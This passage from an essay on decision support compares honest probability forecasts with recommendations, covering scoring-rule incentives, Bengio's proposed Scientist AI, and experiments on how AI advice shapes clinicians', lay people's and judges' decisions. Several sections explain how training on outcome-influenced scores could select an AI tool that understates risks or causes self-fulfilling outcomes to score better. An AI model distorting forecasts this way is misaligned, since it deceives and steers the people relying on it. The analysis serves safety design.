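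If a forecaster honestly reports a 50% chance of success for A and 10% for B, the district tries A. The forecast is off by 0.5 whether or not A works, so the squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the district tries B. B fails nine times in ten, giving a squared error of 0.01, and works one time in ten, giving a squared error of 0.81, so the average is 0.09. Understating A's chances therefore gives the forecaster a much better score, but it raises the chance that the gate stays jammed from 50% to 90%.

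An audit would find nothing wrong, because methods that the forecaster rates at 10% work one time in ten, and nobody tries the methods it lied about. The forecaster has also made no recommendation.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. It asks a series of experts for forecasts and pays each for improving on the previous one. When the last expert is asked, the current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. An honest correction would make the company choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. The expert does better by correcting the solar forecast and also claiming that wind has no chance. The company then chooses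 solar, the worse investment, and rewards the expert for having been right about it.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company also has to divide each score by the probability that it would choose that option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

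In the sluice gate example, the district could try the higher-rated method 90% of the time and the other 10%. It would divide the error by 0.9 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second, which makes the expected penalty the sum of the errors on both methods. The honest forecaster then expects a smaller penalty than the liar, 0.34 compared with about 0.54. But the district would sometimes try B when it knows that A is better, which lowers the chance of freeing the gate from 50% to 46%.

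The district can make random choices as rare as it likes, but the scores for rarely tried options then become enormous. Random choice is hardly an option for more serious decisions. No official could let a hospital flood one time in a hundred to keep a forecaster honest, and a forecaster who knew that would not believe a threat to do so. Chen and colleagues find that the condition has some exceptions when there is a single expert, but too few to be of much practical use.

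Recommendations are easier to elicit. If the district asks one expert which method to use and pays a bonus only if the gate opens, the expert does best by naming A, and the district can follow the advice every time. Chen and colleagues prove that similar payments work for a wide class of deciders, including anyone who wants the highest expected value. They do not work for someone who would rather toss a coin than choose either option, as an official might when two equally deserving streets need the last load of sandbags. The proof also requires that the expert care only about the expected payment.

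The district might want both a recommendation and a forecast of its results. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that if the decider always follows the advice, payment can give the expert a positive reason to be honest about the best action and its expected value, but not about the probability of any particular outcome. A bonus for accurate probabilities would make the expert prefer options that are easy to predict. For example, an expert scored on accuracy would rather recommend a plan that is certain to fail than a good plan with ten equally likely results. Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project, which pay out according to how well it goes.

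These theorems are awkward for Kent because they show that honest recommendations are easier to reward with payments than honest forecasts. But they apply only after someone has put a value on every outcome. Paying for success is easy with the sluice gate, which either opens or doesn't. To pay an adviser for good decisions about the archive, the town would first have to decide how bad a flooded archive is compared with a needless evacuation. A payment scheme would leave that judgment to the policymaker, as Kent's division of labour did.

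Training can influence a software tool's forecasts the way a bonus influences a forecaster's. If a developer keeps whichever version of a tool scored best on decisions that its own forecasts had influenced, the developer is selecting, intentionally or not, for the behaviour of the dishonest forecaster. Training a tool only on old records of other people's decisions does not create this pressure.

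### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Suppose a fuel agency publishes the chance of a petrol shortage next week. If it publishes 20%, most drivers carry on as usual and the chance is 20%. If it publishes 95%, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the chance is 95%. Either forecast would be correct once published, so the agency cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

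Rewarding forecasters for accuracy makes this worse, because they would score better by causing the shortage. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the first forecast and about 0.05 for the second, since near-certain events are easier to predict.

In other cases no single forecast can be correct. If the river district releases water whenever the published chance of a flood is above 30%, the true chance might be 5% after a forecast above that threshold and 60% after any other. Giving the probability under each option solves this, since 5% with a release and 60% without one are both true whatever the district does. It would help less in the petrol example, because thousands of drivers react to the forecast and the agency can't choose for them.

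### Steering by disclosure

An assessor can steer people without saying anything false or changing the outcome. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) analyses an assessor who decides in advance what a test will reveal and must then report the result truthfully. The reader knows how the test works and draws the right conclusions from the result.

Suppose the street floods on 10% of stormy weekends. Without further information, official A leaves the archive full. The maker of the flood gauge would like A to empty it as often as possible, perhaps because the maker also rents out vans. A perfect gauge would warn only on the 10% of stormy weekends when a flood was coming. The maker instead builds one that warns before every flood and also on four ninths of the stormy weekends without a flood. It therefore warns on half of all stormy weekends, and a warning means a 20%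 risk of flooding, which is just enough to make A empty the archive. If A needs the risk to be slightly above 20%, the maker can make false warnings slightly less frequent.

A now empties the archive five times as often as with the perfect gauge, although every report is true. A's average loss is 0.4 a weekend, the same as with no gauge, so only the gauge's maker has benefited from it. The perfect gauge would have cut that loss to zero, because A would have emptied the archive before every flood and never needlessly.

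Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an assessor in this position can always do as well by recommending actions as by reporting risks. If the assessor replaces "the risk is 20%" with "empty the archive" and "the risk is zero" with "leave it full", A makes exactly the same choices. Banning recommendations would therefore leave this assessor no worse off. Some control over what the gauge measures and how finely it reports would protect A.

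The equivalence is clearest when there is only one reader and the assessor knows that reader's threshold. A figure is still more useful to a mixed audience than an instruction, even if somebody chose the figure to suit one member. Official B, whose threshold is 50%, would learn from "20%" that the depot can stay as it is, but "empty the building" might mislead B.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build it. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany.

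*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the design. It describes a Predictor that takes a true-or-false statement and gives the probability that it is true. The Predictor's training data separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people have said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website made the claim. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and has less incentive to imitate the people who make it.

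The same device handles preferences. "Red is the best colour" does not count as a valid statement, but "Yoshua prefers red" does. Presumably "the district should open the reservoir gates" would usually enter the data as somebody's opinion. The Predictor could estimate how likely the chief engineer is to hold that opinion, and what would happen if the district followed it, without endorsing it. This comes close to Kent's rule on output. Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether moral claims can be true and do not promise that the Predictor would discover which ones are.

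Their central requirement is more like Kent's rule on organisation, since it removes the analyst's stake in the result. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its training may not reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release. If developers later record the results, they can add them to the data for a future training run as ordinary observations.

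This directly addresses the sluice gate problem. A Predictor trained in this way gains nothing by steering the district away from method A, because no score depends on which method the district tries. The training also removes the reward for causing a petrol shortage, and the objective penalises a Predictor that reports 94% when the evidence supports 80%. But if nobody ever tries method A, even an honest Predictor may have little evidence about it, and the safety argument made by Bengio and colleagues excludes harm caused by honest mistakes of this kind.

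Training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident even when the incentives are good, so they also prove a limit on the probability of this. It is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If at most one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

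The theorem does not give the size of either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because causing a serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and nothing in training without rewards for consequences favors such Predictors. This argument is plausible, but it needs testing more than the rest of their case. They concede that a Predictor might have internal beliefs that it cannot put into words, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the data.

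The paper sets out requirements for a Scientist AI but does not present a finished system. For example, it lacks a complete algorithm for sorting the data into facts and claims. Researchers can already test other models for one of the requirements, consistency. The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. If the chance of a storm is 40%, and the chance of a flood is 60% with a storm and 5% without one, the overall chance of a flood has to be 27%. If a tool gives 45% when asked directly, its user can pick the answer by choosing how to ask. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether leading language models already pass this test without special training, and notes that earlier research found language models breaking even simpler rules of probability.

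Bengio and colleagues also consider forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The Predictor models the publication of a forecast as an event with consequences, so it can separately estimate the chance of a petrol shortage if the agency publishes a forecast of 20% and if it publishes one of 95%. A separate program, the Scaffold, then searches for a figure that would still be right after publication. If there are several, it selects one by explicit, auditable criteria, such as safety. If there are none, it can select the figure that comes closest.

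For the petrol forecast it would presumably publish 20%. Most people would want that, but it is still a choice between two accurate forecasts based on which outcome is preferable. The design moves this choice from the Predictor to code that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes to remove the choice by reporting a set of probabilities instead of one. That represents the situation more faithfully, but drivers who read that the chance of a shortage is either 20% or 95% may well start queuing.

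The Scaffold can also withhold an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability by more than a set amount. McLaughlin and Spiess's strategic silence instead withholds scores near the borderline, because people overreact to them there. Whoever decides which harms count and how much extra risk is acceptable controls part of what users learn, as the maker of the flood gauge did, and the safeguard is again to make the rule public.

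The same mechanism can check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI agent trying to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. Kent would have allowed this kind of assessment. But if a guardrail automatically blocks the patch when the risk is too high, the threshold determines the decision, and there is no official to give a recommendation to or withhold one from. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around the Predictor may pursue goals even if the Predictor does not, and their proof does not cover the safety of such systems.

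Even if the machine has no stake in the decision, the official still does. If the Predictor gives a 30% chance of a flood and official A leaves the archive full, the council will want to know why.

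## Experiments that give or withhold an AI recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that a recommendation can change a decision even when it tells the decision-maker nothing new about the risk. Researchers have tried to find out how often this happens, and whether a bare score has the same effect, by showing people an AI system's output in different forms and comparing their decisions. In some of these experiments, withholding the recommendation protected people from the AI's mistakes. In two experiments with doctors, however, the version that included a recommendation had the best results.

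### The same output as a recommendation and as a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 lay people summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly assigned whether each summary described him as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was a Muslim.

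Some participants decided without AI. The rest got advice from a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to recommend police help more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers needed only 2,000 short example sentences to make the model biased. Some of the participants who got advice saw a recommendation, worded "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag for risk of violence, which appeared whenever the other version would have recommended police help. Under the instructions, the two messages meant nearly the same thing.

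Without AI, participants did not treat the men significantly differently by race or religion. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man. For example, a clinician who called the police for 20% of the white men would do so for about 28% of the African-American men. The odds ratio for Muslim men was 1.49, and lay people showed similar disparities. With biased flags, none of these disparities was significant.

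When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.8, but a flag from the same model had no detectable effect. A perfectly rational reader, like the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, would have reacted to both messages the same way.

The flag also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its recommendations multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7 and its flags by only 1.6, while its flags had no significant effect on lay people. Adam and colleagues did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what people lost by relying less on a fair model. They also caution that stating a man's race outright may not trigger people's implicit biases, so participants may have been less fair to begin with than they appeared.

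### What a bare score does to the decision threshold

A tool that makes no recommendation can still change how people weigh a risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 lay people online. About half decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and the others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a risk score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with no suggested decision.

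A score can lead someone to detain a defendant by raising their estimate of the defendant's risk, or by making them less willing to tolerate a risk they had already recognised. To tell these effects apart, the researchers needed to know how risky participants thought each defendant was. But asking them would have made them all think harder about risk, including those who saw no score. The researchers therefore had a quarter of the participants only estimate risks and the rest only make decisions, and used the average estimate for each defendant to approximate what the deciders believed.

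Suppose people without a score detain half of the defendants whose risk they estimate at 40%, while people with a score detain 60% of the defendants they give the same estimate. If this holds across many defendants, the score must have changed how much risk people will accept, not only their estimates.

Green and Chen found such a change in both settings. Participants who saw scores for defendants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, and in simulations this raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Participants who saw scores for loan applicants became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced lending by 8.3%. The scores also made people's estimates more accurate, but these figures exclude that effect.

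Here the score changed users' thresholds as well as informing them, whereas the decision-theoretic argument for giving probabilities assumes that users keep their own thresholds. A figure for the chance of default draws attention to default, and perhaps away from the government's reason for lending to poor applicants. Fear of blame is an unlikely explanation, since the participants were anonymous online workers who had nobody to answer to. But they also had no experience of running a court or a loan programme. No group received a recommendation, so we can't tell whether one would have changed their thresholds further.

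Professionals may be more selective. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If other professionals do this too, McLaughlin and Spiess's suggestion to withhold borderline scores would help less, because users would already be ignoring many of them. The transcripts come from ordinary work rather than a trial, so they don't show what the caseworkers would have decided without the scores.

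### Facts and arguments instead of an answer

Some tools withhold the AI's overall estimate as well as its recommendation, and show people only facts or arguments relevant to the decision. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether this helps people learn. Participants saw pairs of meals and judged which contained more of a nutrient such as fat. A simulated AI helped them with some of the questions. They answered other questions on the same points without help, to measure what they had learned.

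When the AI named the right meal and explained why, people chose better at the time but learned no more than they did from hearing only whether their own answers were right. They also learned no more when they had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. But when the AI gave only the explanation, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat, people both chose better and learned. They made about 34% of the improvement still open to them, compared with 14% when they heard only whether they were right. Someone who began with 60% correct answers would reach about 74% with the explanations and 66% without them.

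Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people skim an explanation when they already have the answer. This matters for an assessment tool because a user who learns from it is more likely to notice its mistakes later. The experiments did not test whether learning has this benefit, since the simulated AI was always right. They also tested each design separately, so the comparison between designs is indirect. The explanations almost gave the answer away, because someone who reads that avocados are fatty only has to find the avocado, whereas assessing a flood or an illness seldom depends on one fact.

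Miller (2023) makes a more general case for this kind of design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is considering and gives the evidence for and against it, but never says what to decide. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 said they would prefer Bluster. Miller thinks most AI decision tools resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence.

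Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one possibility. Some accept it without checking and follow the AI when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. Others distrust it and reject it even when it is right, and then get little else from the tool. Miller draws on research suggesting that experts start with a few likely explanations and look for evidence that supports or undermines each. A tool that supplies such evidence would fit into this process. He recommends this design for medium- or high-stakes decisions when the person responsible has time to explore the options.

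The show of hands is weak support, since people don't always like what helps them. Miller himself cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were the least popular. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for skin cancer, which displays the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The tool uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is when a diagnosis is true with how common it is when the diagnosis is false. Suppose 10% of moles like the patient's are cancerous. If an irregular border is four times as common in cancerous moles as in harmless ones, seeing one raises the chance of cancer to about 31%. If an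 even colour is three times as common in harmless moles, also seeing an even colour lowers the chance to about 13%, provided the two signs are independent.

A tool that follows Miller's proposal could show the doctor both findings and their weights without giving the 13% figure. Kent would have wanted the figure included, because it is a judgement and not a choice. Without it, the doctor has to do the arithmetic, which may encourage careful thought but may also produce a wrong answer.

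*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a design based on weights of evidence. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions than those who got recommendations and those who got only explanations, and they relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than those who got recommendations to disregard the AI when it was right.

Language models can help in a similar way without recommending anything. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, had people compare two options by uncovering information piece by piece. A language model assistant summarized their notes and asked what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant than without it, especially when the information arrived unpredictably. Nobody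 received a recommendation, so the experiments show only that this kind of help can be better than none.

### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Two groups can make the same number of mistakes but different kinds. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this in an experiment with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, such as a category that several of the words shared. The sets included words that suggested themes that weren't there. GPT-4 produced the AI's answers in advance, and the researchers adjusted them to be right 70% of the time.

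One group had no AI, and a second saw only the AI's yes-or-no recommendation. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw it with a way to explore other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation, as Miller had proposed.

To compare their mistakes, Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can distinguish cases where something is present from cases where it is absent. The criterion, written c, is the person's evidence threshold for saying yes. Both depend on the hit rate H, which is the share of real themes the person reports, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of absent themes the person reports anyway:

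d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who reports 84% of the real themes and 16% of the absent ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone who reports 50% of the real themes and 2% of the absent ones also has a sensitivity of about 2, but a criterion of about 1. Both people distinguish real themes from absent ones about equally well, but the second wants more evidence before reporting a theme.

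The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but people who saw recommendations had lower criteria than people without AI. The criterion was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.21 lower when people could also explore other interpretations, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. This group took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation.

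Benk and Miller report comparisons only with the group that had no AI. Given the standard errors, the difference between the drops of 0.19 and 0.09 could be chance. The case against recommendations with explanations is stronger, which is a problem for designers who add explanations to make people more critical of the AI.

Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a hidden bias, and illustrate the danger with a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong suspect. But participants without AI were already very cautious, with a criterion of 1.16. If such a person had a sensitivity of 1 and half the puzzles contained the theme, they would find it in about 25% of the puzzles that contained it and report it in about 5% of those that didn't. If their criterion fell by 0.34, these figures would rise to about 37% and 9%, and their share of correct answers would rise from about 60% to 64%. An experiment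 with 20 puzzles per person could easily miss a gain of that size.

Whether the shift does harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it does for the archive and the depot. On the same assumptions, a criterion of 1.16 suits someone who thinks a false alarm is about 3.2 times as bad as a miss, and the lower criterion suits someone who thinks it is about 2.3 times as bad. A word puzzle gives no reason for either ratio, so the recommendations probably moved people in a helpful direction. For a forensic analyst, accusing an innocent person might be ten times as bad as missing a suspect, in which case even the unaided participants would not have been cautious enough. Withholding the recommendation preserves people's own criteria, which helps only if those criteria were good.

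Designers should worry that the threshold moved without anyone choosing a new one. An agency that wanted its analysts to be less cautious could tell them so and explain why. A recommendation may cause the same change without the analysts or the agency noticing, because overall accuracy stays the same.

### Two experiments with doctors

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied decisions about badly injured children. Their 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors and other providers from six American health systems. Each participant heard recordings describing 12 simulated patients, most of them borderline cases, and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The time limit for each patient was the length of the recording, about a minute and a half on average, plus 30 seconds.

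The providers had no AI for three patients. For another three, a display collected the patient's vital signs and injuries as they came up in the recording and highlighted anything abnormal. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation once the recording ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The analysis covered 816 decisions, after excluding one provider who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as without AI, a significant difference. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of help was also not significant, so the experiment does not show that adding a recommendation improved decisions. The risk prediction also appeared at the same moment as the recommendation,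 so any improvement could have come from the prediction instead.

The timing raises a further doubt. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, and in 134 of the 408 decisions for which the AI had a recommendation ready, the provider had moved on to the next patient before it appeared. Yet the answers that providers settled on before the recording ended were right 64% of the time for patients with recommendations and 55% of the time for patients with information alone. The recommendations account for some of this gap, because they led providers to correct early mistakes, which removed those mistakes from the count. But providers made only 16 such corrections after a recommendation appeared, probably too few to explain the whole gap.

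Providers showed little sign of over-reliance. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and from a right answer to the wrong one only twice after seeing an incorrect recommendation. Most had already formed a view, so they used the recommendation to check it. One emergency doctor found it useful even when it was wrong, because it made the doctor stop and think.

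Others disliked being given a recommendation. A surgeon objected that many of these decisions "are based on values and not data", which is close to Kent's reason for leaving the choice to policymakers. Several participants feared legal trouble if they ignored the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess included this kind of penalty for departing from a recommendation in their model. In interviews before the experiment, though, some doctors had wanted clearer advice. One doctor who was shown a display reading "medium risk" asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

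Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested doctors on harder choices. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI compared each patient with 100 similar past patients and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. When the researchers checked it against the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than the original doctors', but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

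The experiment used six complex cases and 228 American critical care doctors. For each case, the doctors chose among 14 to 16 treatments, which five specialists had rated beforehand. Each doctor handled one case without AI and received one type of advice for all the others. The advice was a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

| What the doctors saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
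|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did significantly better than the options to avoid. None of the three types differed significantly from no AI in the main analysis, although the single recommendation came close. It did better than no AI in one supplementary analysis, which also counted nearly optimal treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice.

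Doctors did surprisingly well with advice that was usually wrong, though they did not simply ignore it. The share who chose exactly the treatment the AI named rose from 8% without AI to 27% with the recommendation, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Other doctors adapted the recommendation. They might, for example, accept the AI's plan for fluids but change the blood pressure drug. When the advice was poor, doctors who chose a treatment one step away from it were much more likely to be right than those who chose something further away.

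The less direct advice did not have this benefit. Doctors who saw options to consider tended to pick one of them whether the list was good or bad. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Doctors' comments suggest a reason. Some were confused by conflicting options with similar confidence. Several who saw a single recommendation said it made them think again about the patient, and one "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

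This fits an earlier study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, in which Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) showed 25 doctors eight kinds of AI information and asked them to think aloud. The information helped the doctors resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. Researchers miss these effects if they only count how often people accept a recommendation.

The sepsis experiment used six cases, so it is hard to separate the quality of the advice from the peculiarities of each patient. It also used specialists' ratings as a stand-in for what would have happened to the patients. The AI ranked treatments only by deaths in hospital. One of the six patients had advanced cancer and wanted to go home to his family, a goal the ranking did not account for. Three doctors asked for a tool that considered goals other than survival.

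### Why the results differ

The experiments are easier to compare side by side.

| Experiment | Participants | What people saw without a recommendation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | 438 clinicians and 516 lay people | A flag for risk of violence | Biased recommendations skewed decisions, but biased flags did not |
| Green and Chen | 2,140 lay people | A risk score (nobody saw a recommendation) | Scores changed how people weighed risk |
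| Gajos and Mamykina | 221 to 268 lay people per experiment, plus a replication | An explanation | People learned from an explanation alone, but not when a recommendation came with it |
| Benk and Miller | 290 lay people | Evidence and uncertainty to explore | Accuracy was the same, but recommendations lowered the evidence threshold |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 trauma providers | Organised patient information | Information with a recommendation beat no AI, and information alone did not |
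| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 critical care doctors | Lists of options to consider or avoid | A single recommendation beat options to avoid, but nothing clearly beat no AI |

The results differ partly because the AIs made different kinds of mistakes. Participants in the hotline experiment decided fairly on their own, so a biased model could only make them less fair. The trauma providers had more to gain, since they were right about 56% of the time without AI and the recommendations were right 75% of the time. In the sepsis cases the AI was worse than the doctors, but its recommendation did no detectable harm. This may be because a doctor with 15 possible treatments can move part of the way towards the AI's advice, while someone choosing between an ambulance and the police can only follow or reject it.

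Expertise only partly explains how people respond to recommendations. The hotline clinicians followed biased recommendations about as readily as fair ones, which skewed their decisions much as it did lay people's. But calling the police is not a medical decision, and their training may not have prepared them for it. The sepsis doctors faced a decision from their daily work, and most rated themselves experts at it, which may be why they could see how to improve a poor recommendation. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task lowered their thresholds as much as anyone else, but these were lay people who were good at word puzzles.

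Withholding a recommendation can also slow decisions. In the word puzzles, exploring evidence took nearly 20 seconds longer per decision than reading a recommendation. That delay would hardly matter to an official planning next year's flood defences, but it could use up most of the time a trauma team has left. Miller's proposal excludes such emergencies. In the trauma experiment, neither display slowed the providers down, probably because the information appeared while they were listening and they did not have to search for it. Most of them had formed an opinion before the recommendation appeared, and it might have caused more over-reliance if they had seen it first.

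The experiments differ most from Kent's design in what the researchers withheld. Kent wanted analysts to give odds and leave the choice to the reader. The hotline flag was a judgement without odds. The nutrition explanations and the trauma display offered facts without an overall judgement. The sepsis options, with labels such as "low risk of mortality", were a kind of recommendation. Doctors who do badly with a list of treatments to avoid might still do well with a probability of survival under each treatment.

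Only Green and Chen showed people a numerical risk with no suggested decision, and they did not compare it with a recommendation. To test Kent's rule directly, researchers would tell one group of trauma providers that a child has a 35% chance of needing blood, give a second group the same figure with advice to transfuse, and give a third group no AI. They would need to count unnecessary and missed transfusions separately, and to ask the providers beforehand how much worse they consider one than the other. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether a change in the providers' threshold for transfusing was an improvement.

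Even that test would leave out the fear of blame. The cases in all these experiments were simulated, and nobody faced a lawsuit or an angry council for overruling the AI. If McLaughlin and Spiess are right about how people respond to that prospect, recommendations will influence real decisions more than they influenced these simulated ones.

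## Risk scores in courts and the law's line between score and decision

Judges who overrule a risk tool when setting bail may have to answer to reporters, voters or a victim's family. In 2011, Kentucky gave its bail judges a recommendation in addition to the risk rating that most of them already used. This change is the closest thing to a real-world test of what a recommendation adds.

### A recommendation added to a score

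After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. Often the judge sets money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to leave jail. In Kentucky in the spring of 2011, court employees phoned judges within a day of an arrest and described the defendant and the alleged crime, and the judges decided in a few minutes. The employees could also mention a risk level, which came from a checklist of 12 questions. For example, another pending case added seven points, and a prior failure to appear in court added two. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges heard the level but not the points.

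On 8 June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature, not the checklist, determined the cut-off for recommending leniency. It chose 14 points because it wanted fewer people in jail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32%. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points.

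Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for those just below. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because these defendants also had a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 for whom judges waived money bail.

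The law also required discussion of the risk level, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. An earlier draft, which McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides?*, put the increase at 50%.

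Albright also examined defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk points. Any judge could see without the label that they were low risk, yet the share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Who takes the blame

Albright argues that judges changed their decisions because the recommendation protected them from blame. If a judge waives money bail and the defendant commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake. After June 2011, a lenient judge could point out that the legislature had recommended leniency. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of people who are worse off for overruling advice predicts the same change.

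The evidence that decisions changed is much stronger than the evidence for why they changed. Albright rules out the theory that recommendations matter only because they reveal the risk level, but supports the theory about blame mainly with anecdotes. In one, New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In another, a school therapist asked "you're just going to let them go?" about a patient whom an algorithm had rated as high risk.

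Kentucky's judges may have had other reasons. Some may have thought they ought to respect the wishes of elected legislators, whether or not anyone would blame them. Others may have learned from the recommendation what the risk labels meant. "Moderate" doesn't specify a probability, so a judge who had taken it to mean dangerous might have concluded from the law that it meant fairly safe. This second explanation is weaker for defendants with no points, since nobody would have thought them dangerous.

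The study has other limits. It has less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its checklist that March. The court records do not show what the judge and the employee discussed on the phone. The 150-page law also changed much else, including which offences led to an arrest, though Albright left out the cases that change would have affected. Albright measured judges' decisions but not what defendants did afterwards, so the study can't show whether the decisions got better.

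A recommendation in a statute probably also gives a judge more protection than one from a company's software. Albright cites some evidence from another setting, David Hausman's research on the American immigration agency ICE. The agency's release rate fell by half after its risk tool stopped recommending release. But ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the missing recommendations.

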